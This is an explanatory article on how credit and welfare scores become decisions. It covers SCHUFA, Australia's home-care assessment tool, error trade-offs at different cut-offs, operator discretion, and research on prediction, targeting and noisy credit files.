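# Automated scores in lending and social support: their errors, and why staff treat them as orders

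## How a score turns into a decision about a loan or a benefit

A score is a number or category that an institution computes from data about a person and uses to decide on credit or support. Banks use scores to judge whether an applicant will repay a loan. Public agencies use them to decide how much home care an older person receives, which jobseekers get extra help and which benefit claims to investigate.

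A score becomes a decision only once someone has set a cut-off, the value at which the outcome changes, for example from approval to refusal. In many institutions, the score also goes to an operator (the loan officer, caseworker or assessor who handles the case). Whether an operator can correct a wrong score depends partly on how much discretion the rules and software allow, which can differ between desks in the same bank.

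### A loan application

Suppose a tenant in Germany asks her bank for a loan. A front-desk employee takes down her details, and the bank requests a score from a credit reference agency. According to the German financial regulator BaFin, such an agency analyses a person's credit activities and past payment defaults and supplies a value that represents their creditworthiness. SCHUFA, the best-known German agency, announced a new score in March 2026. It runs from 100 to 999, and SCHUFA describes it as the sum of points for twelve criteria.

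The tech news site mobiFlip published the points in *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*, so the applicant's score can be worked out. She has no payment defaults (264 points). She has had a bank account for over 20 years (69), a credit card for over 15 (81) and the same address for over 20 (94). She has no revolving credit line (36), and she has not applied for a new account or card in the past year (117). She gets no points on the other six criteria. She took out three instalment loans in the past year, all still open, and one has more than six years to run. More than three companies outside banking enquired about her. She has no mortgage, and SCHUFA has no identity check on file. Her total is 661, which is classed as "acceptable" (642 to 708). An existing mortgage would have added 55 points and moved her to "good".

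For *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), the Berlin research institute HIIG interviewed bank staff about what happens next. In the procedure it describes, the bank feeds the agency's score into an internal model that works like a traffic light. Green means approval, red means refusal, and yellow sends the file to a risk analyst, who reviews the finances and makes the final decision. Front-desk employees can see the score but have no authority to decide when the light is green or red. They can still look for a way round the result. One adviser told the researchers about parents on parental leave whom he would never have expected to get a mortgage, until a caseworker told him to process the case manually.

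The bank tells the applicant yes or no, and she may not learn much more than that. HIIG found that consumers often have little idea why a bank decided as it did, and that employees often lack information about how the system works.

### A home-care assessment

In Australia, an older person who wants publicly funded help at home applies to Support at Home, which began on 1 November 2025. The applicant first waits for an assessment. In *Aged care single assessment system*, the national audit office counted about 113,150 people waiting in October 2025, with an average wait of 53.5 days. An assessor then visits or telephones. Assessors typically have a background in nursing or allied health, according to HelloCare (2025), a news site for the sector. Eastern Health, a health service that carries out assessments, tells applicants to expect the assessment to take 45 to 90 minutes.

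The assessor enters the answers about mobility, memory and daily living into software called the Integrated Assessment Tool. The tool applies the rules in section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025. It assigns the person to one of eight levels of ongoing support, according to The Medical Republic's article *DoHDA nitpicks 'AI' v 'algorithm' rather than answer the question*. Eight levels require seven cut-offs, whereas a simple loan decision has one.

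The level appears on the assessor's screen above two buttons, ACCEPT and OVERRIDE. The assessor completes a support plan and passes it to a second official, the delegate, who makes the formal decision. According to My Aged Care's *Assessor Portal User Guide 10* (2026), the delegate must read the whole record first, and the software shows an error message if the delegate also did the assessment. A delegate with doubts can send the file back for the assessor to review the answers in the tool, but only once.

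Finally, the applicant receives a Notice of Decision. It summarises their needs and goals and gives the level and quarterly budget, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Support at Home program* (2025). For approvals, the delegates' guide also requires the notice to include the reasons, the evidence and the applicant's rights of review.

### Four uses, and two ways to build a score

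The loan score predicts default, defined as a missed repayment within some fixed period. The recorded event that a score is built to predict is called its target outcome, and someone has to choose both the event and the period. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) points out in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, that this choice is easy for some tasks and contestable for others. He notes that people roughly agree on what counts as spam but not on what makes a good employee.

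The home-care score sorts people by their present condition so that those with more severe needs receive more money. It does not have to predict any event. This makes its errors harder to prove, because no later event shows that a level 4 rating was wrong in the way that a default shows that a loan was a mistake.

Employment services use a third kind of score, which estimates a jobseeker's risk of long-term unemployment, to allocate training or counselling. The jobseekers at highest risk do not always get the most help. An agency may spend its money on people at medium risk because it expects help to make the most difference to them.

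A fourth use is to flag suspected fraud or error among people who already receive a benefit. The flag is supposed to start a check, but it becomes the decision when an agency stops payments or demands money back based on the flag alone.

The use does not settle how the score works inside. Austria's employment service developed a statistical model of jobseekers' chances, while Poland's gave points for answers to a questionnaire. A statistical model takes its weights from past cases. SCHUFA names two methods that it currently uses, logistic regression and gradient tree boosting. Logistic regression multiplies each fact about the applicant by a weight, adds the results into a sum z, and turns the sum into a probability:

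p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

In a hypothetical model, an applicant with z = −3 has a default probability of about 5 per cent. If a recent late payment adds 1 to z, the probability rises to about 12 per cent. A bank with a cut-off of 8 per cent would lend in the first case and refuse in the second. Gradient tree boosting also learns from past cases, but it adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to the remaining errors of the earlier ones.

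A fixed-rule system contains only instructions that people wrote, such as which answers lead to which level. The Australian audit office calls the home-care tool a "rules-based algorithm", and the responsible department objected when a journalist called it AI. Point systems can be fixed-rule or learned from data, because a modeller may fit a logistic regression and then round its weights to whole points that anyone can add up.

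Zuiderveen Borgesius recalls that the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s used fixed true-or-false rules, which fitted poorly with facts that come in degrees, such as being old. Some of the best-known failures in welfare administration came from even simpler rules that needed no machine learning. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's fortnights. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars in six months of work and then spent six months on benefits appeared to have earned 1,000 dollars in every fortnight. The scheme treated the apparent earnings during the months on benefits as undeclared income, and the person had to disprove the debt. Michigan's MiDAS system spread quarterly earnings over weeks in much the same way when it accused unemployed people of fraud between 2013 and 2015.

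### Two kinds of error

A lender makes a wrongful refusal when it turns down someone who would have repaid, and a wrongful approval when it lends to someone who does not repay. In social support, a wrongful refusal means denying help to someone entitled to it, and a wrongful approval means giving help to someone who is not. Setting a person's home-care level too low is a wrongful refusal of part of the support. "Wrongful" describes only the result. For example, a bank that lends at a 5 per cent risk of default has not made a mistake when one borrower in twenty fails to repay.

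The table uses ten invented loan applicants to show how moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The third column shows whether each person would repay, which no bank knows when it makes the decision.

| Applicant | Score | Would repay | Cut-off 650 | Cut-off 690 | Cut-off 750 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 820 | yes | approved | approved | approved |
| B | 790 | yes | approved | approved | approved |
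| C | 760 | yes | approved | approved | approved |
| D | 740 | no | wrongful approval | wrongful approval | refused |
| E | 720 | yes | approved | approved | wrongful refusal |
| F | 700 | yes | approved | approved | wrongful refusal |
| G | 680 | no | wrongful approval | refused | refused |
| H | 660 | yes | approved | wrongful refusal | wrongful refusal |
| I | 630 | no | refused | refused | refused |
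| J | 600 | no | refused | refused | refused |

With the cut-off at 650, the bank makes two wrongful approvals and no wrongful refusals. At 690 it makes one of each. At 750 it makes no bad loans but refuses E, F and H, half of the six people who would have repaid. To maximise profit, the bank would choose among these cut-offs by comparing what a default costs with what a good loan earns. No cut-off avoids both kinds of error, because D, who will default, scores higher than three people who will repay. Avoiding both would take a score that placed D and G below H, or an operator who noticed something about them that the score did not reflect.

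The bank will see only some of these errors. It finds out about D when D stops paying, but if it refuses H, nobody learns that H would have paid.

### How much room the operator has

At one end of the range, the score is advisory, meaning that the operator considers it alongside other facts and may reject it. SCHUFA describes its own score as "merely a decision-making aid" and says that the lender also considers income, occupation and financial situation, which SCHUFA does not record. An analyst with a yellow-light file works in roughly this way.

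In some systems, the software presents the score as a recommendation that the operator can accept or replace, but replacing it takes more work. My Aged Care's *Assessor Portal User Guide 7* (2026) shows an example from Australia. An assessor who agrees with the recommendation selects ACCEPT, while one who overrides it has to open a second window, pick a new classification, choose a reason and describe it. On the delegate's screen, agreeing takes a click and a confirmation, but disagreeing requires a written comment for each service. An agency can defend the extra step because a recorded reason lets others check the override later, but it also gives a busy operator a little more work every time they disagree.

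In the strictest systems, the score is binding, meaning the operator may not change it. Software can enforce this by omitting the override button, but a rule is enough. Under the same Australian guide, assessors must not move a person to a higher or lower ongoing level, even though the tool technically allows it. They can still override the result to certain other pathways, such as end-of-life care, so one screen carries both an advisory and a binding score.

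The bank's traffic light can likewise be an order or advice. The front-desk employee must follow a red light, but a yellow one leaves the analyst free to decide. The European Central Bank's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), a summary of what thirteen banks told its supervisors, reports that AI models support human decisions on credit except for small retail loans, which banks often automate. The banks also disagreed about what keeping a "human in the loop" means. In some, the human only explained the decision to customers who asked.

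An officially advisory score has the same effect on applicants as a binding one if staff never reject it. Zuiderveen Borgesius observes that many of the risks are similar whether a computer decides alone or only advises, because people may follow its advice blindly, a tendency known as automation bias.

### How common the tools are, and why institutions adopt them

Credit scores reach almost everyone in some countries. In *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), the German consumer federation vzbv cites SCHUFA's own figure of about 68 million people on file, nearly the whole adult population. Opening a current account or signing a mobile phone contract regularly triggers a check, according to the same source. SCHUFA says in *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score* that around 25 per cent of the companies that used its older industry scores have adopted the new twelve-criteria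 score, and it allows a transition until the end of 2028. Hesse (2026) reports in *Neuer Schufa-Score* that other models remain in use beside the new score, including a separate one for mortgages.

Machine learning is less common in lending than the publicity around AI might suggest. Ten of the thirteen banks in the ECB workshops used AI for credit scoring, but the ECB had picked its sample with that use in mind. Those ten were about 67 per cent of the large banks that had reported using such systems, which implies that about fifteen of the more than one hundred banks the ECB supervises directly had done so. None of the thirteen used generative AI to score credit. HIIG found that if-then rules still predominate in German lending. Supervisors are watching for change, and the European Banking Authority's *Risk Assessment Questionnaire (RAQ)* (2026) asks banks whether they use general-purpose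 or agentic AI to assess creditworthiness.

Figures for welfare agencies are harder to compare because each programme has its own tool and counts differently. But when a government builds a score into a national scheme, the score can apply to nearly everyone immediately, as it did for new applicants to Australia's Support at Home.

Institutions give several reasons for adopting scores. The EBA (2025) says AI makes credit scoring more accurate and predictive because it can analyse large, complex data quickly, and banks in the ECB workshops said their models' performance had improved. HIIG adds that automated systems save time, treat cases consistently, and reduce the influence of emotion and personal preference on who gets a loan. BaFin makes a similar point about gut feeling. A manager who worries about favouritism has good reason to want a number that does not depend on whether the loan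 officer knows the applicant's family. Cost also matters, especially for small loans, where an hour of an analyst's time can use up much of the profit.

The stated aim of the Australian home-care tool is for people with the same needs to receive the same support wherever in the country they live. Fixed rules achieve part of this, because the same answers always produce the same level. But two assessors who meet the same person may enter different answers, and if a rule fits a certain condition badly, everyone with that condition gets the same wrong level.

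## What the best decision would be, and why predicting risk is not enough

An override improves on a score only if the new decision is better by some standard, and a bank, an applicant and a regulator may each use a different one. A decision rule is optimal if no other rule that uses the same information and budget gives a better expected result. To apply this definition, someone has to specify whose gains and losses count, how to measure them, and how much money or how many places are available. A rule that maximises a bank's profit may serve its applicants badly. It is fair to compare only rules that use the same information, so an optimal rule can still refuse someone whose repayment nobody could have foreseen.

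### The lender's cut-off

Take a lender that counts only its own profit and has enough money for every loan worth making. It earns m on a repaid loan and loses L on a default. If an applicant's default probability is p, the expected profit from lending is

(1 − p) × m − p × L

Refusal earns nothing, so the lender should lend whenever this amount is above zero. Rearranging gives the cut-off:

p < m / (m + L)

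If a repaid loan earns m = 100 and a default loses L = 900, the cut-off is a 10 per cent risk of default. At that risk, on average, nine out of ten loans are repaid and earn 900 in total, and the tenth defaults and loses 900. Lending to an applicant with a 5 per cent risk brings an expected profit of 50, while lending to one with a 12 per cent risk brings an expected loss of 20.

With the same amounts, the most profitable of the three cut-offs for the ten invented applicants, A to J, is 750, where the bank makes three good loans and earns 300. It loses 400 at 690 and 1,200 at 650. The 750 cut-off also produces the most wrongful refusals. If a default cost only 150, the best cut-off for the same applicants with the same scores would be 690, where the bank would earn 350, compared with 300 at either of the other two.

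All this assumes that p is right. Errors in the data can distort it, and so can the lack of repayment records for people whom lenders refused. A lender short of capital needs a stricter rule. It has to rank applicants by expected profit per euro lent and work down the list until the money runs out.

The formula leaves out the applicant. Suppose a borrower who repays gains b from the loan, perhaps because it buys the car she needs for a job, and a borrower who defaults suffers a harm d from debt collection and a damaged credit record. Someone who counts both sides would lend when

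p < (m + b) / (m + b + L + d)

With b = 200 and d = 300, the cut-off rises from 10 to 20 per cent, so the applicant at 12 per cent gets her loan. With b = 0 and d = 600, it falls to about 6 per cent. Taking applicants' interests into account can therefore lead a lender to lend less, if the loan does them little good and default hurts them badly.

Refusal also affects later applications. A person without a loan cannot build a record of repaying one, and someone refused a mortgage also misses the points SCHUFA awards for having one. A bank that decides one application at a time has no reason to count this loss.

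The formula also treats p as fixed, although the bank's own terms can change it. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, point out that a higher price for a loan can reduce the chance of repayment, and different repayment options can change the default rate. Suppose the bank charges more interest to the applicant whose risk is 12 per cent, so that m rises to 150. The bank would expect to earn 24 if her risk stayed the same, but to lose 7.50 if the larger instalments raised it to 15 per cent. Smaller instalments might instead cut m to 80 and her risk to 7 per cent, and the bank would then expect to earn about 11 on someone it would have refused on standard terms.

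A score learned from past loans cannot show which of these would happen, because the data show only whether borrowers defaulted on the terms they were given. The bank may not notice its mistake, because if it charges more and she defaults, the default seems to confirm the score. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* describes a similar problem in medicine, where a model can predict outcomes accurately and still harm patients once doctors act on it.

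### When a forecast is enough

Some decisions really do need only a forecast. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, contrast two people who care about rain. One has to decide whether to take an umbrella and needs to know only how likely rain is. The other, facing a drought, is considering a rain dance and needs to know whether dancing causes rain. The paper writes the difference as a formula, where X₀ is the decision, Y the outcome and π the payoff:

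dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀)

The first term is the direct benefit of the decision. Calculating it requires a prediction of Y, because an umbrella is worth carrying only if it rains. The second term covers the decision's effect on the outcome, which is zero for umbrellas because they do not affect the weather. For the rain dance, the first term is zero, so the benefit depends entirely on whether the dance causes rain.

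Kleinberg and colleagues list lenders' judgements of creditworthiness among the umbrella problems, where prediction is enough. That fits a bank that offers one standard loan and decides only whether to grant it, because it needs just the probability of default on that loan. A bank that also chooses the interest rate or the length of the loan needs to know how those choices affect the probability of default.

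Kleinberg and colleagues use the example of hip and knee replacement for older Americans on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. An operation costs about 15,000 dollars and takes months of painful recovery, so a patient who dies soon afterwards gains little. They used 3,305 variables from insurance claims to predict who would die between one and twelve months after surgery. They then simulated reassigning operations from the riskiest tenth of patients to eligible patients with a middling risk of death. Across Medicare, this would avert 10,512 futile operations but postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived the year.

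"Prediction Policy Problems", which examines whether predicted risk of death should guide who gets a joint replacement, leaves out deaths in the first month to keep the problem to pure prediction, since the surgery itself may cause them. The paper also considers whether the riskiest patients had the most to gain. Physiotherapy, joint injections and visits to doctors for joint pain varied little with the risk of death, which is indirect evidence that the benefit of surgery did not vary much either. An agency that awards support by risk score also assumes that the benefit varies little with risk, often without checking.

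### Need and effect

The purpose of support is to change the outcome. An agency offers training to a jobseeker who is forecast to be unemployed for a long time so that they find work sooner. It can give its training places to the people who are worst off or to those who would benefit most, and these may be different people.

The two policies can differ widely. In an invented example, an agency has six jobseekers, two training places and a score that perfectly predicts how long each person will stay unemployed without a place.

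| Jobseeker | Months unemployed without training | Months unemployed with training | Months saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 24 | 23 | 1 |
| Ben | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Cem | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Dora | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Emil | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Fay | 3 | 3 | 0 |

If the agency follows the score, it trains Ada and Ben and saves three months of unemployment, whereas training Cem and Dora would save fourteen. Greater accuracy cannot close this gap, because the score already has no errors. It predicts the second column, but the agency needs the fourth to decide whom to train.

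The agency might still prefer to help Ada and Ben if it believes that a month matters more to someone who has been out of work for longer. If a month saved for Ada or Ben counts less than three times as much as a month saved for anyone else, the best choice is still Cem and Dora. If it counts between three and eight times as much, the best choice is Ben and Cem. The ranking by need, which selects Ada and Ben, gives the best result only if their months count more than eight times as much.

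Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022), in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, express the same trade-off as a general rule. Let Y be what a household would have without help, Δ the amount that help adds, and W a function that converts living standards into welfare and rises more slowly at higher levels. For small effects, the value of helping a household is roughly

W′(Y) × Δ

where W′(Y) is the welfare from one extra unit at that living standard. Ranking by need alone is right if Δ is the same for everyone. Ranking by effect alone is right if an extra unit is worth the same to everyone. In any other case the agency needs both numbers.

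The researchers tested the rule on 4,749 poor households in rural Kenya that were eligible for cash from GiveDirectly, a charity one of them co-founded. The experiment had assigned the transfers to villages at random, so they could estimate the money's effect as well as who was poor. They used 16 facts of the kind agencies already collect for means tests, such as household size and major possessions, to predict each household's consumption without the transfer and the amount the transfer would add. The half with the greatest predicted need consumed 45 per cent less per person than the half with the greatest predicted gain, but the money's effect on household consumption was 64 per cent larger in the second group. Larger households tended to do better without the money and to gain more from it, while households headed by young or old people were more often among the poorest.

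The researchers then asked whom a planner would choose under standard assumptions about how quickly the value of extra money falls as people get richer. For consumption, assets and income, the planner would choose at least as many of the households that gained most as of the poorest households. The later journal article by Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) is more guarded than the working paper. It concludes that targeting by deprivation alone is unattractive "unless the planner's preferences are extremely redistributive".

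The study covers one programme in one place, and everyone in the sample was already poor enough to qualify, so it does not show that agencies should pass over poor people for those who are well off. There was some evidence that the poorest gained more on an index of food security, although the index is measured per person and every household received the same transfer, which puts large families at a disadvantage. Haushofer and colleagues also suggest that an agency could give cash to those who gain most from it and use other programmes to remove the obstacles that hold the poorest back.

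It is harder to learn how much help will benefit people than to learn who needs it. A single survey can show who is poor, but measuring an effect takes a comparison with similar people who did not get the help. In the Kenyan data, households that ordinary regression predicted would gain a great deal gained much less than predicted. An employment agency that directs its help to jobseekers at medium risk is therefore guessing about the effects unless it has tested who benefits.

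### The recorded outcome and the goal

Even leaving aside the effects of a decision, a score may predict something other than the outcome the institution wants. A bank wants profit over the life of a loan, but its score may predict only whether a borrower will miss a payment within a year. A borrower who misses one instalment and then pays everything back with fees can earn the bank more than one who repays the whole loan after three months. An employment agency wants people to find lasting work, but its records may show only when they left the unemployment register, so someone who gave up looking can have the same entry as someone who found a good job.

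Wang and colleagues call this a target-construct mismatch, meaning that the recorded outcome differs from what the developer cares about. In their example, American courts use risk tools that are meant to predict crime but predict arrests, which also depend on where the police patrol. A model can get better at predicting the recorded outcome without bringing the institution any closer to its goal. The usual accuracy figures do not reveal this, because developers calculate them against the same recorded outcome. To check, the institution has to collect other data, such as people's earnings two years after a training course.

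### The argument against predictive optimization

Wang and colleagues combine this problem with several others into a general case against deciding people's futures by prediction. Their argument has seven steps:

1. It covers systems that use machine learning to predict an individual's future and then make a decision about that individual. Wang and colleagues call this predictive optimization. Credit scores learned from past loans fall within it, while the fixed rules of Australia's home-care tool do not.
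2. Developers justify such systems by claiming that they are accurate, fair and efficient.
3. Seven weaknesses undercut these claims. Good predictions may not lead to good decisions. The target outcome may differ from the goal. The people in the training data may differ from the people the system is used on. Many social outcomes are hard to predict by any method. Error rates differ between groups. A proper appeals process uses up much of the money the system saves. And people change their behaviour to improve their scores.
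4. These weaknesses come from the ordinary steps of building such a system, so a redesign cannot remove them without losing what made the approach attractive.
5. The weaknesses recur in practice. Wang and colleagues examined eight systems, including the model of the US lender Upstart, and found at least partial evidence of every weakness in every system.
6. A system that exercises power over people must, at a minimum, do what its owners claim it does.
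7. The presumption should therefore be against such systems, and the developer should have to show why a particular one is acceptable.

The fifth step has less support for lending than for criminal justice. For Upstart, there is direct evidence of only one of the seven weaknesses, the limits to prediction. For the other six, Wang and colleagues rely on closely related systems or their own analysis, and they attribute this gap to the shortage of published research and companies' secrecy. They chose the eight systems from a list of 47 for being consequential, widespread and well documented. Such a sample can show that the weaknesses are common, but not that every system has them.

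The fourth step depends partly on how Wang and colleagues define predictive optimization. They recommend simpler models that people can inspect and experiments that measure the effects of decisions, but they say each such change moves a system away from that definition. That may be true, but a bank that has made these changes still uses a credit score and has answered some of the objections.

In their 2023 draft, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues called predictive optimization as a whole "presumptively illegitimate". In the abstract of the journal version (2024), they say instead that the concerns cause it to fail on its own terms. They already distinguished between uses in the draft, with a stricter standard for governments than for firms, for burdens than for opportunities, and for decisions where people cannot go elsewhere. Lending is hard to classify on the last point, because a refused applicant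 can try another bank, but in Germany that bank may well ask the same credit agency.

### Judging a tool against the alternative

An obvious reply is that an institution that drops the score has to use loan officers, fixed rules or a lottery, which are also imperfect. Most of the seven weaknesses apply to loan officers too. An officer who refuses people she considers risky is also predicting default, never learns whether they would have repaid, and has no better idea of how a higher interest rate would affect them. Wang and colleagues concede that human judgement is noisy, costly and biased, and that simple rules can be crude. They also accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every available alternative, including shutting it down, would leave the flaws in place or cause other serious harm.

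They suggest, among other options, a partial lottery, which draws at random among everyone who meets a minimum standard. German data allow a rough comparison between prediction and a pure lottery. In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) trained a model on administrative records to predict how long newly registered jobseekers would stay unemployed. The model was weak by most standards, with an R² (the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions account for) of 0.15, where 1 is perfect. Even so, an agency that screened the 10 per cent of jobseekers with the longest predicted unemployment would find 28 per cent of those who stayed out of work for more than a year, compared with about 10 per cent under a lottery. If the agency screened a quarter of all jobseekers, it would find 56 per cent with the model and 25 per cent with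 a lottery.

Low accuracy is therefore a poor reason to prefer a lottery if the aim is to find people at risk. But the comparison with a lottery does not show whether the help then works, so that objection remains. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues make a related point in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a study of bail decisions that is favourable to algorithms. They warn that the value of such tools depends on a clear link between predictions and decisions and on sound estimates of what would have happened otherwise.

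A fair comparison would apply the score and the alternative to similar people, with the same budget, and measure the result the institution wants. The reply is compatible with the argument for shifting the burden of proof, because usually only the institution or its supplier has the data to make that comparison, and a refused applicant cannot be expected to make it.

### Better predictions or more places

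An agency with money to spend has another alternative to a better score, which is to help more people. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues compare the two with what they call the prediction-access ratio:

ratio = (gain from expanding capacity) / (gain from improving prediction)

The gain is the increase in the share of the worst-off whom the agency finds. The agency should expand capacity if the cost of expanding, divided by the cost of better prediction, is below the ratio of the two gains. Suppose adding one percentage point of capacity gains twice as much as raising R² by 0.01. If the extra capacity costs 150,000 euros and the better model costs 100,000, the cost ratio is 1.5, so the agency should hire caseworkers. If the capacity costs 250,000 euros, the agency should improve the model instead.

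In a simplified mathematical model with normally distributed outcomes, the ratio is at least 1 for any R² between 0.15 and 0.85. This holds when the people the agency is trying to find make up between 3 and 50 per cent of the population and the agency can screen no more people than that. When capacity is very small, the ratio can become very large. Better prediction is worth most when the agency has almost no ability to tell people apart, or when its predictions are nearly perfect and it has just enough places for everyone in need. Most real programmes lie between these extremes.

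The results from the German records, which cover 274,515 jobseekers, broadly matched the theory. About 15 per cent of unemployment spells lasted more than a year. With perfect predictions, an agency could find all of these cases by screening 15 per cent of jobseekers. With the actual model, it would have to screen roughly 40 per cent to find three-quarters of them.

The researchers also replaced their model with a decision tree only four questions deep, which fits on a single sheet of paper. Depending on capacity, the tree found 1 to 8 per cent fewer high-risk jobseekers than the model, but an agency could make up the loss by screening somewhat more people. Caseworkers can read the tree and see why it puts someone in the high-risk group. According to Wang and colleagues, the American credit-scoring company FICO found that complex models performed only slightly better than simpler regression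 models, and kept the simpler ones because people could interpret them.

These results do not apply to every use of scores. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues assume that screening someone who is not at risk does no harm. That is reasonable for an offer of counselling but not for a fraud flag that can stop a family's income. Their measure also counts the at-risk people an agency finds, even if the agency has nothing useful to offer them.

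Extra capacity, however, reduces the conflict between need and effect. If the agency with six jobseekers had four training places instead of two, a ranking by need would reach Ada, Ben, Cem and Dora and save 17 months, compared with 19 for the best possible choice. With two places, the ranking by need saved 3 months and the best choice saved 14. Doubling the places would therefore save this agency's jobseekers more months than replacing its needs score with perfect knowledge of who benefits.

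### Ranking when places are scarce

When an agency cannot add places, how it turns scores into a queue matters more. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares two methods. Under strict ranking, the agency serves everyone in the top category, then everyone in the next, until the places run out. Under weighted shares, each category gets a fixed share of the places, so people in every category have some chance of getting one.

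Their analysis shows that strict ranking can produce very large relative gaps between social groups even if the agency treats everyone within a category alike. This happens when one group is rare in the top category. Suppose 40 per cent of one group and 1 per cent of another get a place, a ratio of 40 to 1. If a larger budget raises both rates by one percentage point, the ratio falls to about 20 to 1, but the gap stays at 39 points. An official who looks only at the gap in points would miss that the second group's chances have doubled.

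Moon and Guha illustrate the two methods with shelter data from a large North American city, assuming that housing is available for only 5 per cent of the people in shelters, or 468 people. Families rank above single adults in their example, and refugees are more likely than other residents to be in families, so under strict ranking 5.5 per cent of refugees and 4.4 per cent of the others would get housing. The gap is only about one percentage point, but refugees' chances are 26 per cent higher. If families instead received 70 per cent of the places and single adults 30 per cent, refugees' chances would be 13 per cent higher. The weights are arbitrary, and the example leaves out individual need. Members of families would also lose about 140 of the 468 places to single adults, which the comparison of refugees with others does not show.

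## Where the errors in scores come from

Errors in scores carry over into the cut-offs and queues based on them. A score can mislead because it predicts the wrong outcome, the records are poor, the training data leave people out, or the outcome depends on events that nobody could foresee. These problems have different remedies. A lender can collect more data on an applicant with a short credit history, but it cannot learn from any file that she will lose her job next spring.

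### Thin and noisy credit files

Credit scores are based on past borrowing, so there is little data for scoring someone who has borrowed little. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, explains that people with few loans and credit cards are hard to assess, especially if they have one or two blemishes on their record. A late payment on one of fifteen accounts is a small part of a long history, but if the borrower has only two accounts, there is almost no other data to show whether she forgot a bill or is in serious trouble.

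Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, measured how much this reduces accuracy. They linked the credit records of 50 million Americans to data on property, lenders, and estimated income and ethnicity. They checked how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted default among mortgage applicants over the next 24 months. Their main measure was the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a random person who defaults has a worse score than a random person who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The AUC was 7 per cent lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9 per cent lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

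The gap had two likely explanations. The scoring model might fit these groups badly, since US law bars it from using ethnicity and most of its training data come from other people, or the groups' credit files might contain less information. Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on 364,979 applicants, using up to 219 facts from each file. Building a separate model for each group, or giving the groups equal weight in training, hardly changed the gap.

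The contents of the files mattered more. The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14. It was 0.82 for people who had never defaulted and 0.72 for those with a serious past default. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts. These differences in files explained roughly half of the gap in accuracy. The rest was concentrated among people with no earlier default. Adding records of payday loans did not reduce it, and the researchers suspect that less stable incomes make a first default harder to predict.

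Noise can lead to refusals even when the score happens to be right. A lender who knows that a score is unreliable gives it less weight and relies more on the average for similar applicants. In simplified form:

estimated risk = w × risk indicated by the score + (1 − w) × average risk

The lender gives the score a weight of w and the group average a weight of 1 − w, and w is closer to 1 when the score is more precise. For example, an applicant's score correctly indicates a 4 per cent risk, and the average risk in her group is 16 per cent. If w is 0.8, the lender estimates her risk at 6.4 per cent. If w is 0.4, the estimate is 11.2 per cent, and the lender refuses her if its cut-off is 10 per cent.

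Blattner and Nelson used a fuller version of this model to estimate the effect of more precise scores. The typical error in the score was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. If scores were equally precise for both groups, the approval rate for minority applicants would rise by 8 percentage points, closing about half the gap. Nearly half of that increase would come from lenders refusing fewer people whose true risk justified a loan. The approval rate for low-income applicants would rise by only 0.8 points, partly because better scores would also identify more bad risks. These estimates assume that errors are normally distributed and that lenders make no excess profit.

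A later study disputes the claim that better models cannot help. Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, combined a neural network with gradient tree boosting and tested the result on the credit records of a million American households. For people in the poorest fifth, the AUC rose from 0.735 with a conventional credit score to 0.855 with the new model, and for everyone else it rose from 0.867 to 0.908. The gap between the two groups shrank by more than half. The new model also did almost as well on thin files as on thick ones.

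Differences between the two studies might explain their disagreement. Blattner and Nelson looked only at mortgage applicants, and their own machine-learning models were about as accurate as the commercial score, so they may not have tested the best available method. Albanesi and Vamossy's finding is firmer for income and age than for ethnicity. In their main sample, they classed people as minority if they lived in a postal area where most residents were Black or Hispanic. Among mortgage holders whose ethnicity they could observe directly, minority borrowers fell about one percentile in rank relative to other borrowers under the new model.

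Postal areas are a poor substitute for individual data on ethnicity. The company behind VantageScore had found that its score was equally accurate across ethnic groups. In *Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026) linked credit files to census and tax records for more than 25 million people. They reproduced the company's finding and showed that it depended mainly on using postal areas to guess ethnicity.

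The same data suggest that a lack of accounts is not the main reason for low scores. By age 30, Black Americans had 10 accounts on average and White Americans had 11. Late payments explained far more of the difference in their scores than the age or type of their first account did. The most common problem was an unpaid household bill, such as for phone or electricity, that had gone to debt collectors. Giving people more accounts would therefore leave most of the gap in scores. These findings concern how high the scores are, whereas Blattner and Nelson studied how precise they are, so both can be right.

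### Outcomes that nobody records

A lender's records do not show whether refused applicants would have repaid, a problem known as selective labels. A model trained on those records therefore learns only from applicants the lender approved.

Loan officers' past approval decisions can distort a model's scores. Suppose officers approve self-employed applicants only when they know the business has plenty of orders. The bank's records will show that self-employed borrowers repay well. A model trained on those records may then rate all self-employed applicants as safe, including those the officers would have refused. The bank would discover the mistake only after it had replaced the officers with the model.

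Lenders call their attempts to estimate whether refused applicants would have repaid "reject inference". The simplest approach is to ignore these applicants and assume that the others resemble them. Blattner and Nelson instead looked at how people refused a mortgage handled their other debts, such as credit cards and car loans. More than 90 per cent of applicants had some other loan on file. Blattner and Nelson counted an applicant as having defaulted if any such debt was at least 90 days overdue. A stricter or looser definition would change the errors. For example, counting every missed card payment would catch more people who would default on a mortgage, but also many who would repay it.

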